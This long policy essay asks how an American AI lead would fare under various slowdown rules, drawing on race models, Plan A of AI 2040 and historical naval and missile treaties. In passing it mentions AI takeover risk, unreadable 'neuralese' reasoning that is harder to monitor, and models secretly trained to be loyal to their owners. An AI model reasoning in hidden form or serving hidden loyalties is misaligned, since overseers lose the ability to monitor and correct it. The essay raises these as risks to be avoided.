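The loss could still be large, judging by the Institute for Progress's figures. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months. If American companies cut their capability research from half their compute to 5%, while Chinese companies continued to spend half, the American advantage in research compute would fall from 16 times to 1.6 times, which is worth only about two months. This is a rough inference. The lead would take time to shrink that far, and Chinese companies would have less to copy in the meantime. But the inference suggests that the proposed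 5% is close to the lowest share that would keep the United States ahead for long.

ChinaTalk is more optimistic about rules that delay the release of finished models without slowing development. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to distil it. The American companies' private models would keep improving, so the true gap might stay the same or even grow. But because such a rule does not slow research, it does nothing about dangers that arise inside the companies.

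### Rules that could raise global risk

The AI Futures rules look less attractive in Gan's model, where the leading country obeys one of the rules while the follower develops AI as fast as it can and learns about safety at half the leader's rate. A "catastrophe" in the model is a disaster caused by either country's AI.

| Rule for the leader | Does the leader stay ahead? | Shortest catch-up time | Risk if danger ends when one country finishes | Risk if both must finish |
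|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 9.9 months | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month stop, all compute to customers | No | none | 71% | 96% |
| 12-month stop, with safety research | Yes | none | 29% | 94% |
| 5% for capability, 25% for safety | Yes | 4.5 months | 41% | 86% |
| Minimum age for research models | Yes | 3.9 months | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | Yes | 1.5 months | 97% | 99% |

When Gan leaves the follower out, the risk ceiling lowers the danger from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, and the age rule lowers it to 68%. With a racing follower, both rules raise the global risk, from 80% to 97% under the risk ceiling and to 87% under the age rule.

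The difference comes from when each rule slows the leader. Three-quarters of the danger arises in the second half of the capability index, which takes only three months at full speed. The risk ceiling and the age rule mainly slow the leader in that half, when its models are already very capable, and this gives the follower time to draw almost level. For a while, two programmes are then dangerous instead of one, and the follower's is the less safe. The follower's contribution to global risk rises from 13 percentage points in an unrestricted race to 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the age rule.

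Fixed shares of compute spread the delay over the whole period. The follower's contribution still rises, to 31 points, but the leader's falls from 67 to 11. The two 12-month stops both use up the leader's entire catch-up time, but the risk is 71% if all the compute goes to customers and 29% if the leader uses the freed compute for safety research.

This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's advice. The project criticises fixed shares because they add most of the extra time early. It prefers slowing down late, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI can help with safety research. That is sensible for a leader with no close rival, but in Gan's model the late period is also when a rival can do the most harm.

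The finding that two of the rules increase the risk depends on the main version's assumption that the danger ends for both countries as soon as one reaches top-expert-dominating AI, perhaps because the winner can defend against the other's systems. Under that assumption, any delay near the finish prolongs the danger. If each country instead remains dangerous until it reaches that level itself, the risk is 99% with no rule, 99% with the ceiling and 97% with the age rule, so the two rules do little good but no longer increase the risk.

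The risk also depends heavily on the follower's safety work. When both countries must finish and the leader spends 7.7% of its compute on capability and 25% on safety, the risk is 90%. It falls to 51% if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader normally does, and to 35% if the follower learns at its own slower rate but adopts half of the leader's safety progress. This strengthens the case for publishing safety research, even if some of it helps a rival build better models.

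Gan's rules also stay fixed as the follower gets closer to the leader. The AI Futures Project would relax the risk ceiling if China sped up, and would set its initial level to keep the United States ahead. A government that saw its rival's catch-up time falling would probably relax the rule well before that time reached 1.5 months. The figures of 97% and 87% are therefore best read as a warning about rigid rules that slow a leader late, not as forecasts for the project's proposed rules. They also depend on the project's illustrative 75% risk for a full-speed race.

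### Export controls and limits on distillation

One way to allow for a slowdown is to hold China back at the same time. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that tighter controls on chips and distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. The paper argues for staying ahead, not for slowing down, but a larger lead would also give American companies more time to slow down before China caught up.

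Anthropic claims that chips are the main constraint on Chinese companies. It cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But Chinese companies also get American chips. US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Some Chinese companies rent restricted chips in foreign data centres, which is possible because American export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this loophole in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by the time Anthropic published its paper.

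Anthropic also wants Congress to make clear that large-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts is illegal, and to help companies share information about it. Tighter chip controls would help limit this distillation, since a company needs compute to train on the outputs it has copied.

In Gan's simulations, such measures also lower the global risk if the leader uses the extra time to pause longer. After the longest possible pause, the risk is 29% without these measures, 24% if the follower's own research is a quarter slower, and 18% if diffusion is half as fast. These figures assume that the danger ends when one country finishes.

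Limits on distillation lengthen the American lead, but they also weaken one of the arguments for slowing down. If Chinese companies can no longer copy American models, slowing American development will no longer slow them much. A leader would then need a lead of about 12 months, instead of six, to pause for a year.

American companies have already made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be copying outputs. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic claims early evidence shows that distillers now collect 90 to 99% less data. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to recover hidden reasoning succeeded less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

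Hiding a model's reasoning is also less effective at protecting its coding skills. A customer who uses the model to write software can still see the code and most of the steps the model takes, and can test whether the code works. Resellers in China provide access to Anthropic's model, Claude, through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' exchanges with it as training data. Coding is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research, so China may be able to keep copying the skill in which a lead is most valuable.

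### What the companies support

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, Amodei asked for external evaluators inside companies, common safety standards and international coordination on the rate of progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay. Critics called the informal agreement a cartel.

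Altman had already told reporters in July that he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to pace AI, and that OpenAI had helped to write the employees' letter. Neither the discussions nor the letter set a limit on the speed of development. The White House accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September covers safety controls and audits, but it doesn't limit speed either. Gan expects the companies to race as fast as before under the accord, because each still gains as much from speeding up.

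By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI were proposing different kinds of limit. Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait would limit speed, while OpenAI proposed a ceiling on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. According to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), the ceiling would move as safety methods matured, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

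If these rules applied to every company, Amodei's proposal would delay each generation of models but let the leader stay ahead. OpenAI's would make the leader stop at each threshold until it could prove its next model safe, and followers could catch up during the wait. But a ceiling far above today's models would have no effect yet, and a leader with good safety evidence might pass each threshold quickly.

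Amodei opposes a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the government seeks an agreement with China. If China insisted on racing, he would want the companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

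Under Lifland's fallback, American companies would slow down while they were comfortably ahead and speed up as China approached. In effect, this is a rate limit that applies only at the frontier and ends before the follower catches up. It would require a reliable estimate of the follower's capabilities, including those of any models it has kept secret, and it would let the follower close most of the gap before the leader responded.

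The same condition would work less well between American companies. The top place on the Epoch index has changed hands about every seven weeks, so a company that promised to slow down only when it led by several months would rarely have to do so. A pledge that depends on every rival's agreement can also fail, because a single refusal releases the company that made it. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this point about Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, which it describes as applying only if all the company's rivals did the same.

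### What pauses cost in 2026

A few companies slowed down in 2026, and their experience gives some idea of what a developer loses by doing so. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Tech Trenches reports. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its strongest models in September and says this did real harm to its competitive position, according to Yicai.

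Both companies are describing their own sacrifices, and neither says which rivals gained or by how much. Anthropic had a stronger reason to be careful in the prospectus it filed in October, because false statements to investors carry legal risk. It warned there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, but it did not measure any slowdown that had already occurred.

The Mythos delay also differed from a research pause, because Anthropic kept the model from most customers but could still use it and build on it. Rivals could overtake its public models without overtaking its private ones, and they had less chance to distil Mythos while only selected partners could use it. Anthropic may therefore have lost more of its commercial lead than of its research lead.

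Anthropic's later delay is closer to a real slowdown. The company moved the first stage of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 and transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work. Smaller research projects continued, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that they would make up for part of the lost time. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can check either date.

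Anthropic also continued to release products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7% on the day it announced the delay, though index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. A six-week delay could erase almost all of a lead that usually lasts seven weeks, but any loss would appear only when the next generation of models came out, well after the announcement.

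## AI 2040 Plan A: a slowdown that lets other developers catch up

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project also published *AI 2040*, a larger proposal that would bind China as well as the United States. It tells a year-by-year story in which the two countries slow AI down together, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls the policy Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Unlike most people who propose slowing AI down, the group wants trailing developers to catch up with the leader.

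### From the halt to the restart

The story begins with a halt to all large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029, which is close to what MIRI's treaty would require. The two governments also locate the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that the other side can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, reports the group's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips.

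In AI 2040 Plan A, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train stronger models in the early 2030s under a "moving capabilities ceiling". Both governments raise the ceiling at the same time and at the same rate, and people everywhere can use the resulting models.

Around 2035, the capability ceiling stops rising at roughly the level of top-expert-dominating AI. Researchers then use these systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. Governments give AI systems the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons in about 2040, once researchers are confident of the answer, and work on superintelligence starts soon afterwards. Astral Codex Ten attributes the quick restart to storytelling and describes a wait until 2100 as acceptable if safety required it.

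### Limits on level, limits on speed

Plan A combines several designs, and they affect a lead in different ways. The effects in the last column are inferences.

| Part of Plan A | Type | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month halt in 2029 | Freeze in place | Preserves it |
| Ceiling that both governments raise together | Rising capability ceiling | Closes it if followers advance faster than the ceiling rises |
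| Limits on progress in algorithms | Rate limit | Preserves it unless followers can copy |
| Cap on growth in chip and robot production | Rate limit on resources | Preserves ratios if every country gets the same percentage |
| Compulsory publication of research | Diffusion | Closes much of it |
| Pause at top-expert-dominating AI | Fixed capability ceiling | Closes the rest |

The plan caps the production of robots and computing power at fourfold growth a year, according to a passage quoted in the review *Plan A by AI 2040*. Companies need permits, which cost around $200,000 per robot. Summaries can make it sound as if the law limits economic growth to one doubling a year, and the podcast summary *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes growth of roughly that size. The group behind the plan forecasts that, under the cap, American output would grow by a little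 over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, doubling about every 14 months. The reviewer expects governments to adopt weaker restrictions, but still guesses only 30 to 60% a year.

The cap exists partly because economic growth can itself create a dangerous lead. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of American and Chinese economies that start at the same size and grow by 150% and 100% a year, respectively. After ten years, the American economy would be about nine times as large as the Chinese one.

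*Plan A by AI 2040* expects dividing the cap between countries to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. The United States would object to allowances based on how many robots each country already had, because China is ahead. An equal allowance per person would shrink China's lead. For chips, the positions would presumably be reversed, since the United States has more of them and would gain from a rule based on existing stocks.

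### How publication removes a lead

A supplement, the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, explains how the plan's publication rule, "total research transparency", would work. Companies would do all their training and experiments in special research data centres, which they would still own. Model weights and some of the training data would stay hidden, even from the companies' own researchers. Nearly everything else, including code and experimental results, would be open to anyone who asked. The public could also buy computing time in these data centres and run experiments on the newest models, with the same access as the companies' staff.

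The data centres would limit outgoing information to about a megabyte a second to keep anyone from smuggling out the weights. Users would bid for this capacity, and copies of whatever they took out would go into a free public database. A trailing company could therefore read about a leader's new method almost as soon as the leader had tried it.

This would close a gap only if the follower were allowed to use what it learned. In Gan's equations, a speed limit on all progress preserves the gap no matter how much the follower could copy. Plan A limits the discovery of new algorithms and sets a capability ceiling, so a developer below the ceiling could presumably adopt published methods as fast as it could.

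Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead and each developer may gain 0.5 points a month from its own research. Without copying, the gap stays at 10 points. If copying also closes 10% of the remaining gap each month, the gap halves about every seven months. If publication raises that rate to 20%, the gap halves about every three months.

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* adds that openness would make it easier for countries to agree on a slowdown, which would give followers more time to catch up. This is true if the slowdown applies at the frontier, but not if a speed limit holds followers back equally.

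Publication would remove only part of a leader's advantage in methods. The group's "very rough" estimate is that about 67% of progress in algorithms would leak. The rest would not, partly because some progress comes from large datasets, and the data centres would not publish all of them. The group also estimates leakage under two more secretive arrangements. If researchers worked inside a secure site but could go home, and auditors released only censored reports, about 47% would leak. If the researchers could not leave or communicate with the outside world, about 14% would leak.

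If better methods were worth 8 index points to the leader, it would keep about 2.6 points under full transparency, 4.2 under the censored version and 6.9 under the strictest one. The group mainly considered leaks to secret projects and doesn't estimate how quickly those leaks would happen, so this calculation is only a rough guide to what a lawful competitor would learn.

The group also expects publication to weaken the incentive to race. Its example is "neuralese", a form of AI reasoning that humans can't read, which would make models harder to monitor. Today each company has a reason to investigate neuralese in case a rival develops it first. If rivals could see every result immediately, the research would bring little competitive advantage. This argument may be overstated, because the company that makes a discovery could still be the first to use it, and a company with more chips could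 benefit more from it.

Under Plan A, governments steer companies towards improving their models with more computing power and away from finding better algorithms, because chips are easier to control than ideas. Chips would therefore account for more of any remaining lead.

### Why the AI Futures Project wants rivals to be level

The group fears that whoever controls the best AI will end up with most of the power. Because AI systems can be copied, the owner of the best one could soon run a very large number of copies. Selling access to the public does not solve the problem, because a company could secretly train its models to be loyal to its owners, or a government could order it to do so. In a crisis, the people in charge of the machines could also cut off everyone else's access.

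The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* is about 70% confident that the plan would lead to many roughly equal AI systems. If several companies in several countries had similar models, customers could switch to a competitor, and people whose government used AI for propaganda could perhaps consult a foreign model.

A balance of power between countries does not prevent power from becoming concentrated within one of them. Dave Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that AI could concentrate power further in China's party-state even if China never led the world in AI.

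Having more developers at the frontier also increases the risk of an accident or theft. To contain this risk, Plan A relies on heavily guarded data centres and a ceiling low enough for the guards to remain effective. But published research would also reach secret projects, which could use it on hidden chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In *Additional Research for Plan A*, the group says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain quite uncertain. Plan A protects against leaks mainly by slowing the discovery of new algorithms, so that there is less to leak.

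### Two laboratories from 2029 to 2040

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leading American laboratory is at 200 index points when the halt begins and a trailing Chinese one is at 190. Training resumes at the start of 2030 with a ceiling of 200, which rises by 5 points a year until it stops at 225 in 2035. The Chinese laboratory can gain 10 points a year with the help of published American research, or 6 without it. The last column shows what would happen if research stayed secret and a uniform rate limit of 5 points a year applied until both laboratories reached 225.

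| Date | American laboratory | Chinese laboratory, research published | Chinese laboratory, research secret | Chinese laboratory, uniform rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2029, halt begins | 200 | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| Start of 2030, training resumes | 200 | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| Start of 2032 | 210 | 210 | 202 | 200 |
| Start of 2035, pause begins | 225 | 225 | 220 | 215 |
| Start of 2037 | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 |

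During the halt, the American laboratory keeps its 10-point lead. If research is published, the Chinese laboratory catches up at the start of 2032, and the two then rise together. If research is not published, it is still 5 points behind when the pause begins and needs another ten months to catch up. Under the uniform rate limit, it needs two years.

The long pause would therefore bring the two laboratories level in all three cases. Publication would prevent the American laboratory from ever having top-expert-dominating AI to itself. Two years alone with such a system could be enough to turn a technical lead into a military or economic one, especially if the system could design better weapons or run factories.

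The former leader might still have more chips, and so could run more copies of an equally good model. When the ceiling is lifted in 2040, the laboratory with more chips could pull ahead again, as in Gan's simulation of a leader that restarts after a long stop. In the story, however, AI systems that both countries trust can by then stop either country from using force.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

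A country that left the deal would want to keep its chips and race ahead. Plan A tries to prevent this by making each country's data centres easy for the other to attack or seize, which the group calls "mutually assured compute destruction". In the story, China builds its new data centres in Canada, near American forces, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, near Chinese forces. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips to keep the other from capturing them.

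Both countries would then have the published research but very little computing power. Any lead would depend on hidden chips and on how quickly each country could make new ones, which would favour the side with better chip factories. The cap on robots would help, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, because a country with fewer robots would rebuild its factories more slowly.

Friedman doubts that the threat would keep the peace. Nuclear deterrence works partly because some weapons would survive a surprise attack, so neither side has to fire first. These data centres would be valuable and exposed, which could tempt a government to seize or destroy them during a false alarm. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, though both are sovereign countries with their own interests.

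Destroying the world's best computers is also a poor way to settle ordinary disagreements. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for detailing how to monitor and destroy chips without including procedures for making decisions. The height of the ceiling would be an obvious source of conflict, since a leader held back by it would want to raise it quickly, while a follower still below it would gain from delay. Even if the two countries signed the agreement, it might not survive such disputes.

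### Friedman's objection

Friedman thinks the plan wrongly assumes that countries with a shared interest will accept the same deal. The United States and China may both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who should be ahead afterwards. Plan A offers China access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier, which are the terms most likely to make Washington refuse. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Better inspections could show whether each side was complying, but would not make the terms more attractive.

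The earlier example for MIRI's treaty can show when a deal is possible. Consider a race with a 10% risk of extinction and, if extinction is avoided, a 70% chance of an American win. On the example's scale, from 0 for extinction to 1 for winning, this race is worth about 0.68 to the United States and 0.40 to China.

Now suppose a deal removes the risk and divides influence over AI between the two countries, and that the value each country places on the outcome rises linearly from 0.2 if it has no influence to 1 if it has all of it. An equal split is worth 0.6 to each. China would accept that, but the United States would do better by racing. The United States needs at least 60% of the influence to accept a deal, and China needs about 25%, so both would accept a deal that gave the United States between 60% and 75%.

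On these numbers, Friedman is right that the United States would reject an equal split, but a deal that preserved part of the American lead could satisfy both sides. The United States would accept an equal split only if it thought the race carried a risk of at least 21%. A government that shared the AI Futures Project's view of the danger would therefore readily accept such a split, since the group's example of full-speed development carries a 75% risk of an AI takeover.

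Overconfidence could make any deal impossible. If the United States believed it had a 90% chance of winning, while China still put its own at 30%, the United States would demand about 79% of the influence, but China would concede no more than about 75%. The calculation also assumes the two governments could divide influence precisely and trust the division to last. Friedman doubts this in particular, because neither state can be sure it will still want the deal after technology, leaders and relative power have changed.

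Friedman's objection also applies to a deal that keeps research secret but sets a common capability ceiling, because China would eventually catch up under that deal. Publication makes the United States lose its lead faster and more visibly, and the loss is harder to reverse because a published algorithm can't be made secret again.

### Replies and odds

The AI Futures Project makes a fairly strong case that China would agree to a slowdown. As Astral Codex Ten explains it, China shares some American fears about AI and is also losing the race, so it would gain from an enforced tie. Friedman replies that Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI that foreigners could inspect. The Communist Party considers technological self-reliance essential to its security, and inspections could expose military work.

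The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* predicts that the leading AI companies and many parts of the US executive branch will probably oppose full transparency, because it would help the companies' competitors and give a rival state useful information. The Plan A scenario deals with this opposition by assuming that the US government chooses wisely. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, told Lawfare that it is deliberately a bit optimistic about such choices.

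Another answer, from Astral Codex Ten, is that powerful AI would create so much wealth that everyone could be satisfied. This might persuade voters, and perhaps companies, if they expected the deal to make them far richer than they are now. It is less likely to persuade defence ministries, because a country can become much richer and still fear a rival that has grown faster, as the blog's own example of unequal growth illustrates.

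A METR staff member would welcome full transparency because it would make AI companies much easier to oversee, but acknowledges that the United States would have to willingly give up a large part of its lead over China and that its companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets. The American advantage in computing power would probably shrink too, since Plan A regulates competition in chips. The staff member expects governments to settle for a more limited system based on independent auditors. Such a system would probably let the leader keep more of its methods secret, so the US government might accept it more easily.

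*Plan A by AI 2040* is more hopeful about American politics. It predicts that the government will become mostly open to the plan as AI becomes a bigger political issue, though officials will be uncomfortable with the loss of American dominance.

The group does not expect its plan to be adopted. Friedman reports that individual authors give it a 3 to 15% chance of happening, and that the group estimates a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these figures imply only about a 2 to 8% chance that governments adopt the plan and it lasts a decade in good condition. Such a plan can still be worth recommending if the alternatives are worse, but a government would need to know what to do if its rival refused to join.

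Even a willing president would need help. Friedman points out that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would also want something in return for helping to control the supply of chips.

### What the two governments have said

Neither government has endorsed Plan A's terms. Friedman describes official Chinese policy as supporting international cooperation on AI safety but insisting on sovereignty, the right to development and technological independence. Those commitments would make it hard to open Chinese data centres to American auditors. The US Treasury has rejected a pause, arguing that China would not join one.

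The United States and China have at least agreed to talk about AI. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump said the same weekend that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

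Friedman recommends starting with crisis hotlines, which resemble an incident channel, along with advance notice of certain activities and shared tests for the most dangerous capabilities. He would also offer China some relief from export controls in return for meeting its obligations. Hotlines and shared tests would barely affect the American lead. Relief from export controls would let China narrow it, but the United States could stop selling the chips if China broke its promises, whereas it could not withdraw published research.

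## Naval and missile treaties: fixed ratios, freezes and equal ceilings

Friedman doubts that a leader and a follower would accept the same deal on AI. Rivals of unequal strength have signed treaties limiting warships and nuclear missiles, and the records show what each side wanted in return.

Naval and missile treaties used two kinds of ceiling. A proportional ceiling limits each party in line with its existing strength, which preserves the leader's advantage. An equal ceiling gives every party the same limit, so the advantage disappears if the follower builds up to it. A freeze affects a lead in the same way as a proportional ceiling set at current levels.

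### Why Japan accepted a lower ceiling

In February 1922, five powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It limited the total tonnage of their capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that navies then considered decisive. These figures come from the text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922):

| Power | Ceiling (tons) | Share of the American ceiling | Existing ships kept at first (tons) |
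|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 500,650 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 580,450 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 301,320 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | about 218,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | about 180,000 |

The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of their other capital ships, including unfinished ones. With a few exceptions, nobody could start building a new capital ship for ten years. After that, the powers could replace old ships up to their ceilings. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons, so the American ceiling allowed fifteen ships of that size and the Japanese ceiling allowed nine.

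Japan kept ships totaling 60% of the American tonnage, the same share as its ceiling, so the treaty preserved the American lead over Japan almost exactly. Japan had wanted 70%, and the US Navy would have preferred 50%. The difference between 60% and 70% was 52,500 tons, or one and a half of the largest ships allowed.

Japan accepted the lower figure partly because it expected to do worse without a treaty. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, recognised that the limits would also shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat. Isoroku Yamamoto, the naval officer who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, believed Japan lacked the industry to win a building race with the United States. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* quotes him calling the ratio "a treaty to restrict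 the other parties."

In return, the United States promised not to build new bases or strengthen existing ones on most of its Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. Britain made the same promise about Hong Kong, and Japan about several of its own islands. An American fleet crossing the Pacific would therefore have had no major new base beyond Hawaii. Since the United States and Britain also had to keep ships in the Atlantic, 60% of the American total could still make Japan the strongest naval power near its own coast.

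Japan didn't want to scrap *Mutsu*, a new battleship. Under a smaller bargain, it kept the ship and scrapped more of its older ones instead, according to Naval Gazing (2018), a website on naval history. In exchange, the Americans could finish two battleships that were already over 90% complete, and the British could build two new ones.

Britain initially kept 16% more tonnage than the United States but accepted the same ceiling. It had large war debts and faced an American building programme it could hardly afford to match. A leader that expects a rival to overtake it can do better with an equal ceiling than with an open race. France initially demanded 350,000 tons, twice what it got, and accepted the limit on capital ships partly because of concessions on cruisers and submarines.

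### Cruisers of exactly 10,000 tons

Any new ship above 10,000 tons, or with guns larger than 8 inches, counted as a capital ship unless it was an aircraft carrier. Within those limits, a navy could build as many cruisers as it liked.

The limit soon became the standard size. Most British cruisers built during the First World War had displaced about 4,000 to 5,000 tons. After 1922, the major navies built cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, because a smaller ship would have been at a disadvantage against a rival's ship built to the limit. Designers had to save weight elsewhere, and the website Weapons and Warfare describes two early French cruisers of this type as "virtually unprotected".

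The cruiser limit was an equal ceiling on each ship, and navies converged on it. The capital-ship rules combined an equal ceiling of 35,000 tons per ship with unequal ceilings on whole fleets. No power could build a much better battleship than its rivals, but the stronger powers could have more battleships. An AI treaty could similarly combine one ceiling on the capability of any model with unequal ceilings on each country's chips. The leader would lose its advantage in quality but could still run more copies.

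Competition also moved to aircraft carriers. The treaty held the United States and Japan to the same 5:3 ratio in carriers, but allowed each power to convert two capital ships it would otherwise have had to scrap. Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. The treaty did not limit naval aircraft, and by the 1940s carriers and their aircraft had become more important than the battleships the negotiators had argued over.

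### Japan's demand for parity

The powers returned to the cruiser problem at a conference in 1927, and the London treaty of 1930 finally limited the total tonnage of cruisers. Japan again asked for 70% of the American level and got about 60% in cruisers with large guns, 70% in smaller cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* records that the powers also agreed not to start any replacement capital ships until the end of 1936.

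Many Japanese naval officers found the compromise humiliating. When new talks began in 1934, Japan proposed a "common upper limit", the same total tonnage for every major navy. The United States and Britain refused. An equal total would have made Japan far stronger in the western Pacific, since it did not have to divide its fleet between oceans.

In December 1934, Japan gave the two years' notice required to withdraw from the Washington Naval Treaty. One power's notice ended the treaty for everyone, so all its limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In November 1937, Japan began building *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

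The fixed ratio lasted for more than a decade and broke down because Japan, the follower, no longer accepted its inferior position. The ratio may not have been the main cause. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931, and its military leaders wanted freedom to expand in Asia. A slightly higher ratio might have satisfied Katō's generation, but probably not these leaders. The design still carried this risk, because Japan could ask for a better ratio at every renewal, and the leading powers could not grant equality without losing the advantage that had made the deal attractive to them.

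The end of the treaty was at least slow and visible. A power could start building a replacement 17 years after completing the old ship and bring it into service after 20, so the negotiators evidently expected construction to take about three years. That construction time and the two years' notice gave the other navies a long time to respond.

### The missile freeze of 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union began in November 1969. In May 1972 they led to a treaty on missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement on missile launchers, together known as SALT I. After 1 July 1972, neither side could start building new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. Each could keep the submarine launchers it already had in service or under construction, and could add more only by retiring older launchers.

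The agreement froze the two sides at unequal numbers, but missiles could carry more than one warhead. The United States had developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. The historian Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, gives these figures, with the warhead totals taken from a White House letter of June 1972:

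| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,607 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 740 |
| All launchers | 1,710 | 2,347 |
| Warheads | about 5,900 | about 3,700 |

The Soviet Union had 37% more launchers, but the United States had 59% more warheads. Each country could replace old land-based missiles with new submarine-launched ones, up to a total of 950 submarine-launched missiles for the Soviet Union and about 700 for the United States. The agreement did not limit bombers, of which the United States also had more.

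Washington accepted fewer launchers because it had no plans to build more in the next few years. The National Security Archive's *Special SALT Briefing Notes*, which officials wrote to help defend the agreement, put Soviet production at eight or nine missile submarines a year. At that rate, the Soviet Union could have had more than 1,000 modern submarine missiles after five years. New American submarines would not be ready before 1978 at the earliest. The agreement stopped much of the Soviet building programme but did not limit the American MIRV programme.

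The officials argued for comparing the agreement with what would happen without it, not with an ideal agreement. In testimony reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), a critic objected that this comparison relied on presumed Soviet levels five years later and ignored how much the balance had already changed during the talks. The officials conceded that the Soviet Union might not have intended to build more land-based missiles. If so, Washington had given something up for a freeze that limited Moscow very little.

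Each side could accept the unequal freeze because the Soviet Union kept its lead in launchers and the United States was free to extend its lead in warheads. A freeze that preserved only one side's advantage would have been much harder to negotiate, as the next round of talks showed.

### Warheads outside the freeze

In 1969, Gerard Smith, head of the American arms control agency, warned that leaving some weapons unlimited would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Both sides continued to improve their missiles after 1972. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads during the agreement even if the Soviet Union developed MIRVs.

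The Soviet Union first tested a MIRV successfully in August 1973 and began deploying them in 1974. According to Kieninger, it then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. At that rate, it would have closed the 2,200-warhead gap in less than four and a half years if the United States had added none. The United States was adding its own, so this calculation only illustrates how fast an unrestricted lead could shrink. Soviet missiles were also larger, so they could carry more or heavier warheads.

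Kieninger blames Nixon and Kissinger for passing up a ban on MIRVs in the hope of regaining superiority. The officials said the Soviet Union had rejected the limits Washington proposed. The Americans wanted to restrict testing and deployment, which they could observe from outside. The Soviet Union preferred to restrict production and deployment but would not accept the inspections a production ban required. Both accounts could be true, because a government that wants to keep its lead can propose terms it expects the follower to refuse.

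In 1973 the United States proposed freezing MIRVs on land-based missiles. According to *SALT II*, a history from the OSD Historical Office, one option that Kissinger favoured would have left the United States with 350 MIRVed land-based missiles and the Soviet Union with none, but allowed the Soviet Union more launchers in total. Moscow offered no serious counterproposal that summer, and after its successful MIRV test in August it had no reason to accept such terms. A follower that is close to acquiring a capability gives up much more in a freeze than one with little prospect of catching up.

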